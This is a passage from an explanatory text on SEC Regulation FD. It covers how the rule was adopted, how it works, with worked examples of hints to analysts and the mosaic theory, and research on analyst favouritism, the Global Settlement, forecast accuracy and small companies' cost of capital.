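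This is a serious argument, and Bowman, of the analysts' professional association, told the Senate much the same in 2002. Yet very few published ratings were sells, so if private questioning regularly uncovered bad news, little of it reached the ratings. Analysts may have reported it in lower forecasts or in telephone calls to their clients, which small investors would have missed.

The association said that companies were becoming more open without a rule. In a survey by the National Investor Relations Institute, 82% of the companies that held conference calls let individual investors listen, up from 29% nearly two years earlier. The SEC welcomed the change but replied that the press reports it had listed all dated from after it began drawing attention to the problem, and some from after it proposed the rule.

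Opinion outside the brokerage industry was less uniform. The Bond Market Association agreed that companies should not favour chosen recipients, but it expected the proposal to discourage companies from talking to bond analysts. ICI (2000), the trade body for investment funds, wanted the SEC to replace the materiality test with a narrower one covering only information especially likely to move a share's price. The Financial Executives Institute's *SEC Selective Disclosure* (2000) reported mixed views among the members of its committee of finance chiefs and other senior finance staff. Others, including the UK Listing Authority, which supervised companies listed in London, doubted that investors would let companies stop talking.

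The SEC had said that it could not quantify the rule's benefits, and the Securities Industry Association said the same of many of the costs. The disagreement was partly about facts that nobody could check until companies had operated under the rule.

### A narrower final rule

The SEC kept the rule but reduced the legal risk to companies because it thought any reluctance to speak would come from fear of being sued. The original version covered important information given to anyone outside the company, which might have included a supplier told about a new product. The final version covered only information given to people likely to trade on it or advise others on trading. The SEC also said that private investors could not sue for fraud merely because a company had broken the rule, and that it would not punish reasonable mistakes about whether information was material.

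The commissioners voted 3 to 1 for the rule on 10 August 2000. Laura Unger, who dissented, acknowledged the problem but thought the rule was too broad a solution. She later said she had worried about the quantity and quality of information investors would get. The rule took effect on 23 October. That November, Investment Executive's *Levitt defends Fair Disclosure rule at SIA conference* (2000) quoted the Securities Industry Association's chairman as saying that the association's efforts had won "significant improvements", although it still had concerns.

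### How the rule works

Regulation FD applies to most companies with publicly traded shares in the United States, but not to foreign governments or most foreign companies listed there. Within a company, it covers directors, executives, investor relations and public relations officers, and anyone else who regularly talks to market professionals or shareholders. A company is not responsible under the rule when an employee leaks news in breach of a duty to the company. But the rule still applies if an executive has a junior colleague pass on the news.

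The company must publish material nonpublic information if one of these people gives it to a market professional, such as a broker, investment adviser or fund manager, or to a shareholder who is likely to trade on it. Sell-side analysts count as market professionals because they work for brokers.

| Who receives the information | Does the rule require the company to publish it? |
|---|---|
| Sell-side analyst | Yes |
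| Fund manager or hedge fund | Yes |
| Shareholder who could foreseeably trade on it | Yes |
| Anyone, including an analyst, who expressly agrees to keep it confidential | No |
| The company's own lawyer, accountant or investment banker | No, because they owe the company a duty of trust |
| Journalist or government agency | No |
| Customer or supplier, in the ordinary course of business | No |
| Credit rating agency | No under the 2000 rule, if it used the information only for a rating that it published |

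The rule also exempts most communications made as part of a share offering registered with the SEC, because other laws govern disclosure there.

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The SEC excluded them from the rule in 2000 because they published their ratings and it knew of no case of selective disclosure involving one. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered the SEC to remove the exclusion. The SEC's *Removal from Regulation FD of the Exemption for Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) did so from 4 October that year and left the other exclusions in place. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2010) advised that companies need not change how they dealt with agencies registered with the SEC, since rating agencies had never been among the recipients the rule covers, even without the exclusion.

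Information is material if a reasonable shareholder is substantially likely to consider it important when deciding whether to invest. The SEC took this definition from case law and refused to replace it with a fixed list because it believed any list would include some trivial events and miss some important ones. It did name subjects that companies should examine carefully, including earnings, mergers, new products, changes of management or auditor, and bankruptcy.

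How quickly the company must publish depends on what the speaker knew. If he knew that the information was both material and nonpublic, or was reckless in not knowing, the disclosure is intentional and the company must publish the information at the same time. If he made an honest mistake about its importance, the disclosure counts as intentional only if no reasonable person in his position would have made the same mistake. The SEC said it would be more forgiving of an unrehearsed answer than of a prepared statement.

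After an unintentional disclosure, the company must publish the information as soon as is reasonably practicable once a senior official learns of the disclosure and realises, or recklessly fails to realise, that the information is material and nonpublic. The deadline is 24 hours later or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever comes later. If the official finds out at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday, the company has until 2 p.m. on Wednesday; if he finds out at 5 p.m. on a Friday, it has until trading opens on Monday.

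A company can publish by filing a report with the SEC on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events, or by any method likely to reach the public broadly. For quarterly results, the SEC suggested a press release followed by a conference call, announced in advance, that anyone could listen to. In 2000 it did not consider a notice on the company's own website enough by itself.

Only the SEC can enforce the rule. It can order a company to stop violating it, or ask a court for an injunction and a fine, and it can act against the individual responsible. Investors cannot sue for fraud solely because a company failed to publish what the rule required, but they can still sue if the company lied. A manager who gives a tip for personal benefit can still face insider trading charges under Dirks.

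### A hint to one analyst

Suppose the earnings forecasts of the five analysts from the earlier example average $1.04 a share. In mid-September, the company's finance chief sees that it will earn about $1.00. Analyst C, who has forecast $1.03, calls him to check her figures, and he replies, "I'd be careful with that one." She cuts her forecast to $1.00, and her clients sell their shares before the company announces its results.

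The finance chief has given no number, but the SEC said that indirect guidance counts if its meaning is apparent. C's forecast was already a little below the consensus, so she could tell from his remark that most of her competitors were too optimistic. A reasonable investor would probably want to know that. She works for a broker and has not agreed to keep the information confidential. He has seen the internal figures, so he can hardly claim that he did not understand what he was telling her. The company had to publish the news at the same moment and did not, so it has probably broken the rule, even if he wanted nothing in return.

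He would have run the same risk by telling analyst D, who had forecast $1.01, that her figure looked about right. The SEC warned managers against telling analysts in private that earnings would be higher than, lower than or the same as forecast. The warning covers both the "comfort" that analysts used to seek and private efforts to steer forecasts down to a number the company can beat. Managers may still lower expectations in public.

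The result could be different if the company disclosed the news by accident. Suppose an investor relations officer tells C that a large order will ship in October instead of September, without realising that the delay accounts for the whole shortfall. If a reasonable person could have made that mistake, the disclosure was unintentional. The company complies if it publishes the news promptly once a senior official understands what has happened. If C's clients sold shares in the meantime, the rule gives the buyers no claim against the company.

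The finance chief had several lawful choices when C called. SEC staff guidance (2009) suggested that a manager who does not want to confirm an earlier forecast can say "no comment". He could also have announced the shortfall first. Earlier staff guidance let a company discuss information with a chosen audience as soon as it had filed the same information publicly.

The rule would also have let him tell C in confidence. But the Securities Industry Association asked what an analyst should do if she had promised to keep quiet about a company in serious trouble. She could leave a recommendation in print that she no longer believed, or she could stop covering the company and let clients guess why. The association thought analysts could not accept such terms and predicted that very few would sign confidentiality agreements.

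### What managers may still do

Regulation FD does not require a company to disclose information that it has told nobody. A manager may, for example, keep a bad quarter secret until the results are due if he tells no one. The rule therefore permits companies to say less, as its opponents feared they would.

Managers may also still choose whom to meet. The new rule would not have stopped Mellon Bank from withdrawing Michael Mayo's dinner invitation, or FDX from keeping Paul Schlesinger out of its analysts' meeting, as long as nobody revealed material news there. The SEC's suggested format for earnings calls lets the public listen but gives no analyst the right to ask a question. The SEC had objected to the exclusion of critics, but it tried only to reduce the information they would miss.

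They might still miss a good deal, because the rule lets managers give analysts details that are not material. An analyst may combine these with her own research to reach an important conclusion, as small tiles form a mosaic. Suppose the finance chief of a pump maker with 100 million shares mentions that one of its plants has been running two shifts a day this quarter. Most investors could conclude little from this. But an analyst may know that the plant usually runs three shifts, that each shift produces about 2 million pumps a quarter, and that the company earns about $2 on each pump. She can work out that the missing shift will lower profit by $4 million, or 4 cents a share, and cut her forecast from $1.04 to $1.00.

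If the finance chief reasonably believed the detail was minor, he has done nothing wrong, even though the analyst ends up with the same forecast as C. The SEC said it did not want to discourage this kind of analysis, which it thought useful to investors, but it did forbid managers to break up material news into harmless-looking pieces. The finance chief would have done that if he had also given the analyst the output of each shift and the profit on each pump so that she could work out the forecast.

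Which case applies depends on what he thought he was revealing, which outsiders will seldom know. *The Missing Piece of the Mosaic*, a law review note on the rule, describes the resulting tension, in which the SEC wants companies to talk to analysts because this makes markets more efficient, yet forbids them to reveal anything material.

Private conversations therefore kept some of their value, and so did good relations with managers. In the earlier example of Lim's model, the analyst did best by adding 2 cents to her forecast, because each added cent got her information that cut her squared error by 4. If the rule halved the value of that information, each cent would cut the error by only 2, and her total squared error after adding b cents would be b² + 16 − 2b. This is lowest, at 15, when b is 1, so she would still bias her forecast, but by half as much.

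## Analysts who downgraded a company, before and after the rule

Chen and Matsumoto looked for favouritism before and after Regulation FD, using roughly 20,000 recommendations in the IBES database from September 1993 to June 2002. They compared each analyst's relative forecast accuracy before and after she issued a recommendation, and treated a change in accuracy as a sign that managers were telling her more or less.

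### Accuracy after an upgrade or a downgrade

Analysts who upgraded a company gained significantly more relative accuracy than analysts who downgraded one, though the downgraders also improved. Both groups can rise in the ranking because most analysts of a company leave their ratings unchanged in any given month, and those analysts can fall. An analyst who has just changed her rating has probably been working hard on the company, which would help her forecasts whether she upgraded or downgraded.

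Here is the comparison with invented numbers, using the accuracy score from 0 to 100:

| | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts who upgraded | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| Analysts who downgraded | 50 | 53 | 3 |

Chen and Matsumoto attribute the five-point difference between the gains in accuracy to managers, who may have given upgraders extra help, withheld help from downgraders, or both. Chen and Matsumoto claim only that analysts with more favourable recommendations received *relatively* more information. This does not show that managers cut critics off, because downgraders' accuracy also rose.

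Chen and Matsumoto also looked at when analysts published their forecasts. An analyst who learns something in a private call can revise her forecast on a day with no public news, while one who relies on public information tends to revise when everyone else does, such as the morning after an earnings release. After the rating change, downgraders issued a smaller share of their forecasts independently of other analysts than upgraders did. This supports the first result without relying on accuracy, but an analyst who had lost interest in the company would also wait for public news.

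Analysts' loss of interest after a downgrade could also plausibly explain both results. Buy ratings interest more clients than sells, so an analyst has a reason to keep studying a company she has upgraded. After a downgrade, her clients may want to hear about something else. Managers may also have shared information before the rating changed. If a finance chief tells a favourite analyst that orders are strong, she may then raise both her rating and her forecast, so the information need not be a reward for the upgrade.

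If fear of managers deters some downgrades, as Matsumoto suggested to the University of Washington, the measured gap could be too small. The analysts who depend most on managers may keep their ratings at "buy", so those who do downgrade may be the ones who can get by without the calls. Their experience would then understate what a more dependent analyst stood to lose.

### The missing gap after October 2000

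Chen and Matsumoto found the accuracy gap before Regulation FD took effect in October 2000 but could not detect it afterwards. This counts against the idea that downgraders had merely lost interest, since clients still preferred buy recommendations after the rule. The change is consistent with the idea that the information came first, because the rule also forbids a finance chief to tell a favoured analyst privately about strong orders.

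The sample covers about 86 months before the rule but only about 20 months after it. If analysts issued recommendations at a steady rate, about 3,800 of the 20,000 came after the rule. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the estimate for the later period would be about twice as uncertain as the estimate for the earlier one.

Suppose the gap before the rule was 5 points with a standard error of 2. The plausible range is then about 1 to 9, which excludes zero, so the gap is statistically significant. Now suppose the rule left the gap at 5 points but the standard error doubled to 4. The range becomes about −3 to 13, which includes zero, and researchers would report no significant gap. To show that the rule closed the gap, they would need evidence that the gaps in the two periods differ by more than chance would explain, which is harder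 than finding a significant gap in one period and not the other.

Other research from the same time suggests that the accuracy rankings did change. Findlay and Mathew (2006), in *An Examination of the Differential Impact of Regulation FD*, found that analysts who had been relatively accurate before the rule got worse after it, while less accurate analysts improved. Some of this would happen between any two periods, because rankings partly reflect luck, which does not last. Their other result is harder to attribute to luck. Before the rule, analysts from large brokers and those who had followed a company for a long time were more accurate than others, but afterwards neither trait explained accuracy. This is what one would expect if private guidance had gone mainly to well-connected analysts and then stopped.

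Even if the gap did close, managers may still have gone on punishing critics. They could have kept ignoring a downgrader's calls, and if those calls were now worth less to her, her forecasts would hardly have suffered. Forecast accuracy is a poor guide to such treatment because it reflects what an analyst learned, not whether anyone returned her calls. Matsumoto thought the rule had discouraged some of the tactics managers used to exclude analysts, although the university's release says only that it "may be marginally effective". Green, Jame and colleagues (2015) class Chen and Matsumoto's work among studies that measure access indirectly. The accounting researcher William Mayew later used a more direct measure, which analysts get to ask questions on earnings calls.

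### The settlement with the big brokers

Chen and Matsumoto's later sample is small because it ends in June 2002, but this also means it predates a second set of reforms, which began to take effect the following month. Those reforms concerned a different influence on analysts, the investment bankers at their own firms.

According to Chen and Palmon's *Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News after Regulation FD*, Congress opened hearings on analysts in June 2001, and New York's attorney general began investigating conflicts of interest between bankers and analysts at Merrill Lynch. In May 2002 the SEC approved rules from the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokerage industry's own regulator. The rules restricted contact between bankers and analysts, banned promises of favourable research, and required brokers to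 disclose conflicts of interest and how many of their ratings were buys, holds and sells. By September 2002 they covered virtually every broker.

Regulators also took action against ten of the largest investment firms, among them Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. They reached an agreement in principle in December 2002 and completed it on 28 April 2003. People usually call it the Global Settlement. The regulators alleged that from about mid-1999 to mid-2001 or later, all ten firms had let investment banking improperly influence research, and that three of them had published fraudulent reports. The firms neither admitted nor denied this. The SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) gives the total as roughly $1.4 billion:

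| Payment | $ million |
|---|---|
| Penalties | 487.5 |
| Repayment of gains (disgorgement) | 387.5 |
| Independent research for the firms' customers | 432.5 |
| Investor education | 80.0 |
| Total | 1,387.5 |

Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup, paid the most, $400 million. The penalties include $100 million that Merrill Lynch had paid in an earlier settlement with the states. A federal judge approved the global settlement on 31 October 2003, together with payments by two well-known analysts, Jack Grubman and Henry Blodget. Their payments brought penalties and disgorgement to $894 million, according to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*.

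The ten firms also had to house analysts and bankers separately and set research budgets without input from bankers or regard to banking revenue. They could no longer pay analysts for banking business, as the bank that Groysberg and colleagues studied had in effect done until then. Analysts could not help pitch for deals or go on the "roadshows" at which companies sell new shares to investors. Each firm had to buy research from at least three independent providers for five years and publish its analysts' past ratings and price targets.

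These terms bound the brokers and had no hold on how companies treated the analysts who covered them.

The settlement makes later research on Regulation FD hard to interpret because both reforms should have made analysts more willing to criticise companies, and they came less than three years apart. If ratings were less favourable in 2005 than in 1999, analysts may have worried less about losing information from managers or about annoying their own bankers. Many brokers also switched from five rating levels to three around 2003. Once "strong buy" and "buy" were merged, an analyst who became slightly less keen on a share could no longer downgrade it, so the numbers of downgrades before and after the switch aren't comparable.

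Comparing brokers can help separate the effects of Regulation FD from those of the settlement, because Regulation FD applied to what companies told analysts at every broker, while the settlement bound only the firms that signed it. Chen and Palmon cite a 2017 study by Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller of how far analysts favoured their own firm's banking clients. This favouritism fell at the large brokers that had settled but fell little at the others. Neither Regulation FD nor the NASD and stock exchange rules can easily explain that difference, because they affected both groups.

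Two more firms joined the settlement in 2004. Its remaining terms lasted until December 2025, when the SEC agreed to end them. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) cites a 2015 rule on the same conflicts from FINRA, NASD's successor. Levitt, the former SEC chairman who had campaigned for Regulation FD, objected in the *Wall Street Journal*, particularly to losing the requirement for a chaperone whenever analysts and bankers communicated. FINRA's chief executive, Cook, replied in *Time to Move On* that its rule covered more than 250 firms outside the settlement. He also pointed to a 2014 share offering in which analysts at several of the settling firms had improperly sought business. Cook was defending his own organisation's rule, but the 2014 case shows that the settlement had not stopped the practice at those firms.

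### Waiting for bad news before downgrading

Chen and Matsumoto studied how managers treated analysts after a downgrade. Other researchers have asked whether analysts delay downgrades. Suppose an analyst has doubts about a company but keeps her "buy" rating because a downgrade would annoy its managers or her firm's bankers. The company then announces bad news and its share price drops sharply. Because her doubts are no longer news, a downgrade will do her less harm, and she issues it. If many analysts behave this way, downgrades will bunch together after large price falls, but upgrades will not bunch together after large rises, because analysts are not afraid to publish good news early.

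Conrad, Cornell, Landsman and colleagues (2006), in *How Do Analyst Recommendations Respond to Major News?*, found that in the 1990s analysts were equally likely to upgrade or downgrade a stock after a large rise in its price, but more likely to downgrade it after a large fall. The difference remained after accounting for investment banking ties and analysts' tendency to copy one another.

Chen and Palmon repeated the work for 1993 to 2000 and extended it to 2001 to 2019. To find large price movements, they subtracted the market's return over three days from the share's return, then divided by the company's standard deviation, which measures how much that difference usually varies. If a share falls 10% while the market rises 1%, and the standard deviation is 4 points, the result is −11 ÷ 4 = −2.75. They kept the lowest 1% and the highest 1% of results, which in the earlier period meant those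 below −2.59 or above 3.13. This gave 109,242 large price movements up to 2000 and 243,071 afterwards.

In the earlier period, upgrades and downgrades were about equal in number after large rises, but downgrades outnumbered upgrades by more than three to one after large falls. The table shows how far the average broker's rating moved towards "sell" in a day, on the five-step scale.

| | 1993–2000 | 2001–2019 |
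|---|---|---|
| After a large fall | 0.022 steps | 0.007 steps |
| After a large rise | 0.001 steps | 0.004 steps |

The movements are small because most brokers leave their ratings unchanged on most days. A figure of 0.022 is equivalent to 22 brokers in a thousand lowering a rating by one step. The difference between falls and rises shrank from 0.021 to 0.003.

Chen and Palmon then used a statistical model that predicts a broker's new rating from its old one, the price movement and other facts about the company. In the earlier period, a larger price fall made a downgrade significantly more likely. In the later period, that effect was no longer significant, and this time a small sample is unlikely to be the reason. The title's "more symmetrically" is a fair description, but analysts still issued more downgrades than upgrades after large falls. In the wider sample, which includes the 20 trading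 days on either side of each event, that imbalance had shrunk only slightly.

Another possible explanation, that analysts downgrade after a fall because they can tell the price will keep falling, is unlikely. Chen and Palmon found that share prices did no worse after downgrades that followed a fall than after downgrades that followed a rise. Conrad and colleagues had suggested that analysts might be copying one another's downgrades. Chen and Palmon argue that there was no reason for the settlement to affect copying, and they found that analysts kept following one another's changes after 2000 even as the imbalance shrank. That makes conflicts of interest the more likely cause.

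The year-by-year results help to separate the two reforms. Analysts still responded more strongly to large falls in 2001 and 2002, when Regulation FD was already in force. The effect disappeared after 2003, except in 2019. If fear of losing managers' information had been the main reason for delaying downgrades, the effect should have begun to fade in 2001. The timing fits the settlement and the related rules better, although the new rating scales began at about the same time. IBES has altered its historical records, for example by removing Lehman Brothers' recommendations in 2008. Chen and Palmon could not rule out that such changes affected their results after 2000.

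This can be reconciled with Chen and Matsumoto's finding that the accuracy gap had disappeared by June 2002. In October 2000, managers may have lost much of what they could offer a friendly analyst, while analysts kept holding back bad news to please their firms' bankers until the rules of 2002 and 2003. Or the accuracy gap may also have lasted until 2002, with the sample too small to show it.

### Analysts who cover a possible employer

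Many banks employ analysts themselves, so an analyst who covers banks may one day want to work for one of them. Regulation FD does not address this incentive. In *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2015) studied 283 analysts from 1999 to 2006 who each covered both banks with research departments, which might hire them, and companies without research departments. Comparing each analyst's forecasts for the two groups removes differences in skill or temperament between analysts. An analyst presumably wants access to managers in both groups, so any difference in her forecasts should come from something other than the desire for access.

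They measured how optimistic each forecast was by comparing its error with the average error of all analysts of that company:

relative optimism = (analyst's error − average error) ÷ size of the average error

If a company earns $1.00 and the average forecast is $1.04, the average error is 4 cents. An analyst who forecasts $1.05 is wrong by 5 cents, so her relative optimism is (5 − 4) ÷ 4, or 25%.

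The analysts' first forecasts of the year were more optimistic for companies that might hire them than for other companies, and their last forecasts were more pessimistic. Ke and Yu found that analysts who walked their forecasts down in this way were more accurate and had safer jobs.

| | First forecast | Last forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2006 | 17.6% more optimistic | 15.1% more pessimistic |
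| Before the Global Settlement | 11.6% more optimistic (not significant) | 12.8% more pessimistic |
| After the Global Settlement | 23.1% more optimistic | 31.5% more pessimistic |

These are percentages of the average error, so the amounts can be small. When the average error is 4 cents, 17.6% is about 0.7 cents. A shift of that size matters little to a long-term investor, but near the announcement it could determine whether a bank beats its forecast.

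The pattern was almost as strong when Horton and colleagues compared possible employers only with other financial companies, mainly commercial banks. But banks with research departments may differ from these companies in other ways. Their trading profits can be hard to forecast, and their executives, who work alongside analysts, may be better than most at publicly guiding forecasts down.

Regulation FD was in force for most of these years, yet the pattern grew stronger after 2003. Horton and colleagues attribute this to a weaker job market after the settlement stopped banks from using underwriting fees to pay for research. They cite a finding that investment banks cut research spending by more than 40% from its 2000 level, the number of analysts by 15% to 20%, and pay by a third or more. With fewer jobs available, analysts had more reason to please the banks that still offered them. Some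 of these cuts would probably have come anyway after the boom in technology shares ended, so the settlement may be only partly responsible.

Horton and colleagues also examined whether the analysts benefited. Among analysts who changed brokers, those whose last forecasts for possible employers had been more pessimistic were more likely to move to a larger firm. Optimistic first forecasts made no difference. Only about 60 of the 886 analysts who moved (7%) covered possible employers. The data identified brokers only by code, so Horton and colleagues could not tell whether any analyst had joined a bank whose earnings they had forecast.

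## After 2000: effects on prices, forecasts and company disclosure

Opponents of Regulation FD predicted that companies would say less once a private remark to an analyst could break the law. Thompson and King (2001), in *Credibility and Information in Securities Markets After Regulation FD*, described companies as having to choose between telling everyone and telling nobody. Researchers looked for signs of either response in companies' announcements, share prices and analysts' forecasts.

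### Comparing the years before and after

Most studies of Regulation FD compared a measure, such as the average forecast error, before and after October 2000. The difference shows the effect of the rule only if nothing else affected the measure, and several other things changed at about the same time.

| Change | Date | How it could affect the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Technology shares collapsed | From March 2000 | Larger price movements, less research on small technology companies |
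| Exchanges began quoting prices in cents | August 2000 to April 2001 | Smaller measured price movements, lower trading costs |
| Recession | From March 2001 | More profit warnings, larger forecast errors |
| New rules on analysts' research and the Global Settlement | 2002 and 2003 | Fewer analysts, less favourable ratings |

Foreign companies help separate the rule's effect from other changes in the market. The rule exempts most of those whose shares trade in the United States, but the same traders buy and sell their shares in the same market. If American shares typically moved 4% on results day before the rule and 5% after it, the rule would appear to have added one percentage point. If foreign companies' shares went from 3% to 3.8% over the same period, only 0.2 points would be left to attribute to the rule.

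The comparison assumes that American companies and foreign companies listed in the United States would have changed equally without the rule. The foreign companies tend to be large and well established, while the American market in 2000 was full of young technology companies whose shares were collapsing. The comparison therefore controls well for decimal prices, which applied to both groups, but less well for the technology crash.

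### Did companies fall silent?

*Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2003) found that companies published more voluntary information about future earnings after the rule took effect. Share prices before an earnings announcement were also closer to where they settled after it, so investors seem to have known at least as much as they did before the rule. *Regulation fair disclosure and earnings information* (Bailey, Li and colleagues, 2003) also found more voluntary disclosure, but only about the current quarter's earnings, so analysts got no such help in forecasting next year's profit.

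*SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, information, and the cost of capital* (Gomes, Gorton and Madureira, 2007) studied American companies from 1997 to 2002. An early version found that large companies became almost twice as likely to announce earnings information voluntarily ahead of their results, while small companies showed no significant increase.

Companies would have made some of these announcements anyway. A company having a bad quarter has good reasons to warn investors, including fear of a lawsuit, and many companies had bad quarters in late 2000 and 2001. Counting announcements over so short a period cannot show whether companies were replacing private hints or had more bad news to report.

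A change in the timing of forecasts is harder to attribute to the downturn. *Management Earnings Forecasts and Value of Analyst Forecast Revisions* (Kim and Song, 2015) examined companies' quarterly forecasts from 1996 to 2009. Before the rule, companies issued most of them late in the quarter. Afterwards, they issued more of them around the announcement of the previous quarter's results, and analysts' revisions moved to the same dates. Public guidance seems to have taken over part of the role of private calls.

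Analysts did not think that public disclosure adequately replaced what companies had told them privately. In a 2001 survey by their professional association, about 80% of sell-side analysts said that guidance had become less available, and 7% said that it had become more available. About the quality of the information they received, 65% said that it had fallen and 12% that it had risen. The association had an interest in reporting these results, but they are consistent with the research, since companies can publish more information while giving analysts less in private.

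### Price movements

Critics of the rule expected it to make share prices more volatile. Heflin and colleagues describe two versions of the argument in *Stock Return Volatility Before and After Regulation FD* (2002). If companies disclosed less, investors would make more mistakes about what shares were worth. If companies replaced a steady flow of hints with occasional announcements, prices would move in jumps.

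The second effect would increase measured volatility even if investors eventually learned as much as before. Suppose bad news reduces a company's value by 10%. If it leaks out through analysts over five days, the price might fall about 2% a day. Researchers often measure volatility by squaring each day's movement and adding the results, which gives 5 × 2² = 20. If the company announces the news all at once, the figure is 10² = 100.

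Heflin and colleagues found higher volatility in the last quarter of 2000 than a year earlier, but they doubted that the rule was responsible. The proportion of days with extreme price movements had not risen, and prices were no more likely to reverse, as they would if investors were making mistakes and then correcting them. Prices moved more when companies gave early warning of their earnings and less when they announced the actual results, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. *The Impact of Regulation Fair Disclosure* (2003) similarly found smaller price movements around mandatory announcements but no overall change once voluntary announcements were included.

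The switch to decimal prices complicates all such comparisons. American exchanges had quoted prices in sixteenths of a dollar, or 6.25 cents. If a share's buying price was $20.00 and its selling price $20.0625, successive trades could move the recorded price by 0.31% without any news. With a one-cent gap, they could move it by only 0.05%. Measured volatility could therefore fall just when the rule was expected to increase it. Bailey and colleagues allowed for the switch and found no significant change in volatility around earnings announcements. They did find more trading, which they attributed to greater differences of opinion among investors.

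*A Re-examination of Information Flow in Financial Markets* compared American companies with foreign companies exempt from Regulation FD and came to a different conclusion about late 2000. American shares became more volatile in the rule's first quarter, while the volatility of the foreign shares did not change, and the paper attributes the difference to the rule. The rapid fall in technology shares that quarter could also have caused it. In either case the effect was temporary, so even the evidence most favourable to the rule's critics shows a period of adjustment, after which prices behaved much as before.

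### The value of analysts' reports

If analysts had been passing on private information from managers, investors should have paid less attention to their reports once managers stopped supplying it. Gintschel and Markov (2002) tested this in *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD*, using forecasts and recommendations published between 23 October 1999 and 23 October 2001, a year on each side of the rule. The average share price movement, up or down, when an analyst published one was 32% smaller under the rule. For example, a 2% movement would have shrunk to about 1.4%.

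Investors had other reasons to lose faith in analysts in 2001, when many shares with "buy" ratings had just collapsed. Gintschel and Markov therefore compared the drop across brokers and companies, and found that its size varied with features related to the amount of selective disclosure before the rule. General disillusionment would not obviously produce this pattern, though it might if investors lost the most faith in the well-connected brokers that had also received the most private information.

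Kim and Song's results suggest another difficulty in interpreting price reactions, which is that analysts often revise their forecasts in response to public news that also moves the price. Earlier researchers had found that prices responded more strongly to revisions made just before an earnings announcement, and took this as evidence that analysts had discovered something. Kim and Song found that the pattern disappeared when they controlled for forecasts that companies had published at about the same time. A change in when companies publish forecasts could therefore change analysts' apparent influence without any change in what managers tell them privately.

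Even so, a fall of nearly a third is some of the better evidence that the rule took something valuable away from analysts. It is also consistent with Chen and Matsumoto's results, which showed no detectable accuracy gap after October 2000.

### Forecast accuracy

Thompson and King report that when the rule took effect, a Morgan Stanley analyst estimated that 25% of the accuracy of analysts' earnings models had come from companies' selective disclosure. Losing that help should have made forecasts worse, unless analysts found the information elsewhere.

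Agrawal and Chadha (2002), in *Who is Afraid of Reg FD?*, compared earnings forecasts for the first three quarters under Regulation FD with forecasts for the same quarters in earlier years. They measured errors as a percentage of the share price and compared forecasts from the early and late parts of the months before each earnings announcement separately. Individual analysts' average error rose significantly in five of the six comparisons, by between 44% and 119%.

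They also compared each analyst's forecasts for the same company before and after the rule, which removes the effect of differences in skill between analysts. Errors still rose, and the increase for early forecasts was equivalent to 30 cents on a $50 share.

That is a very large error for a single quarter, and it is unlikely to be typical of most companies. A few very bad forecasts can raise an average a lot. The median error, which such forecasts hardly affect, rose only in the second and third quarters under the rule. The median error of the consensus forecast rose in three comparisons and fell in the other three. Much of the deterioration was therefore in the worst forecasts, and Agrawal and Chadha found that it was greatest for companies that were small, making losses or in technology.

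Those companies were also the most exposed to the downturn. Agrawal and Chadha gave several reasons why the recession could not be the whole explanation. Average forecast errors had already risen in the quarter that ended in December 2000, before the recession began. Consumer services was the only industry whose total profits had fallen by 10% or more in that quarter, yet errors also rose in finance, technology, basic industries and consumer non-durables. Errors also remained higher when they controlled for losses and sharp falls in profit.

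These checks help, but profits can become harder to predict before they fall. A software company might still have been profitable in December 2000 while its customers were cancelling next quarter's orders. The median error also did not rise in the fourth quarter of 2000, the quarter that best separates the effects of the rule from those of the recession.

*Who Is Afraid of Reg FD?* (2006), the published version of the work by Agrawal, Chadha and Chen, covers nearly ten years around the rule. Forecasts were still less accurate after it, particularly early forecasts and those for smaller companies. This makes sense if private guidance had mattered most early in the quarter, when there was little public information. Later, everyone could read the company's own forecast.

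Analysts' forecasts for the same company also became more dispersed, and the dispersion grew over the years. The recession that ended in 2001 would not explain that growth, though the cuts in research budgets after 2002 might. More disagreement is not necessarily bad for investors. If a finance chief has privately steered five analysts to $1.00 a share, investors learn only what he wanted them to think, whereas independent forecasts might range from 92 cents to $1.08 and show investors how uncertain the profit is.

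Other researchers dispute that accuracy fell. In their published work, Heflin and colleagues found no reliable change in forecast errors or dispersion. Caley's *Savvy Financial Analysts Have Adapted to Regulation Fair Disclosure* describes research by Mohanram and Sunder (2006) in which analysts maintained their average accuracy by looking harder for their own information. The results depend partly on how researchers adjust for the unusually large negative surprises of 2001. The increase in errors can disappear if they hold the size of the surprise constant. But a surprise is partly a forecasting error, so this adjustment may also remove some of the rule's real effect.

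Agrawal and Chadha also found that analysts' accuracy rankings became slightly more stable after the rule. If managers had favoured different analysts at different times, private hints would have shuffled the rankings from quarter to quarter, and ending the hints would make differences in skill clearer. Findlay and Mathew found a different pattern, in which analysts at large brokers had a lasting advantage and then lost it. Both kinds of favouritism could have occurred, but the evidence does not show which was more common.

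### Small companies

The rule's drawbacks appear most clearly at small companies. Thompson and King had pointed out that private information could reward analysts for covering a company. An analyst has little reason to cover a company whose shares her clients rarely trade, but she may do so if its managers tell her things that nobody else knows. The rule stopped companies from offering this incentive.

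Gomes and colleagues found that coverage shifted as this argument predicts. NBER, which circulated an early version of their paper, reports in its summary *SEC Regulation FD Raises the Cost of Capital for Small Firms* that small companies lost 17% of their analysts on average, while large companies gained 7%. After the rule, forecast errors and the volatility of price reactions to results increased for small companies but not significantly for large ones. The small companies had an average market value of $71 million, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Enhanced Stock Disclosure Rules Have Raised Costs for Small Firms*.

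Investors require a higher return from shares they know less about, and this return is the company's cost of capital. As *CFO* reported, Gomes and colleagues estimated that the loss of coverage raised small companies' cost of capital by about 1.38 percentage points a year. If investors expect a company to earn $7.1 million every year forever and require a 10% return, they will pay $71 million for it. If they require 11.38%, they will pay about $62.4 million, or 12% less.

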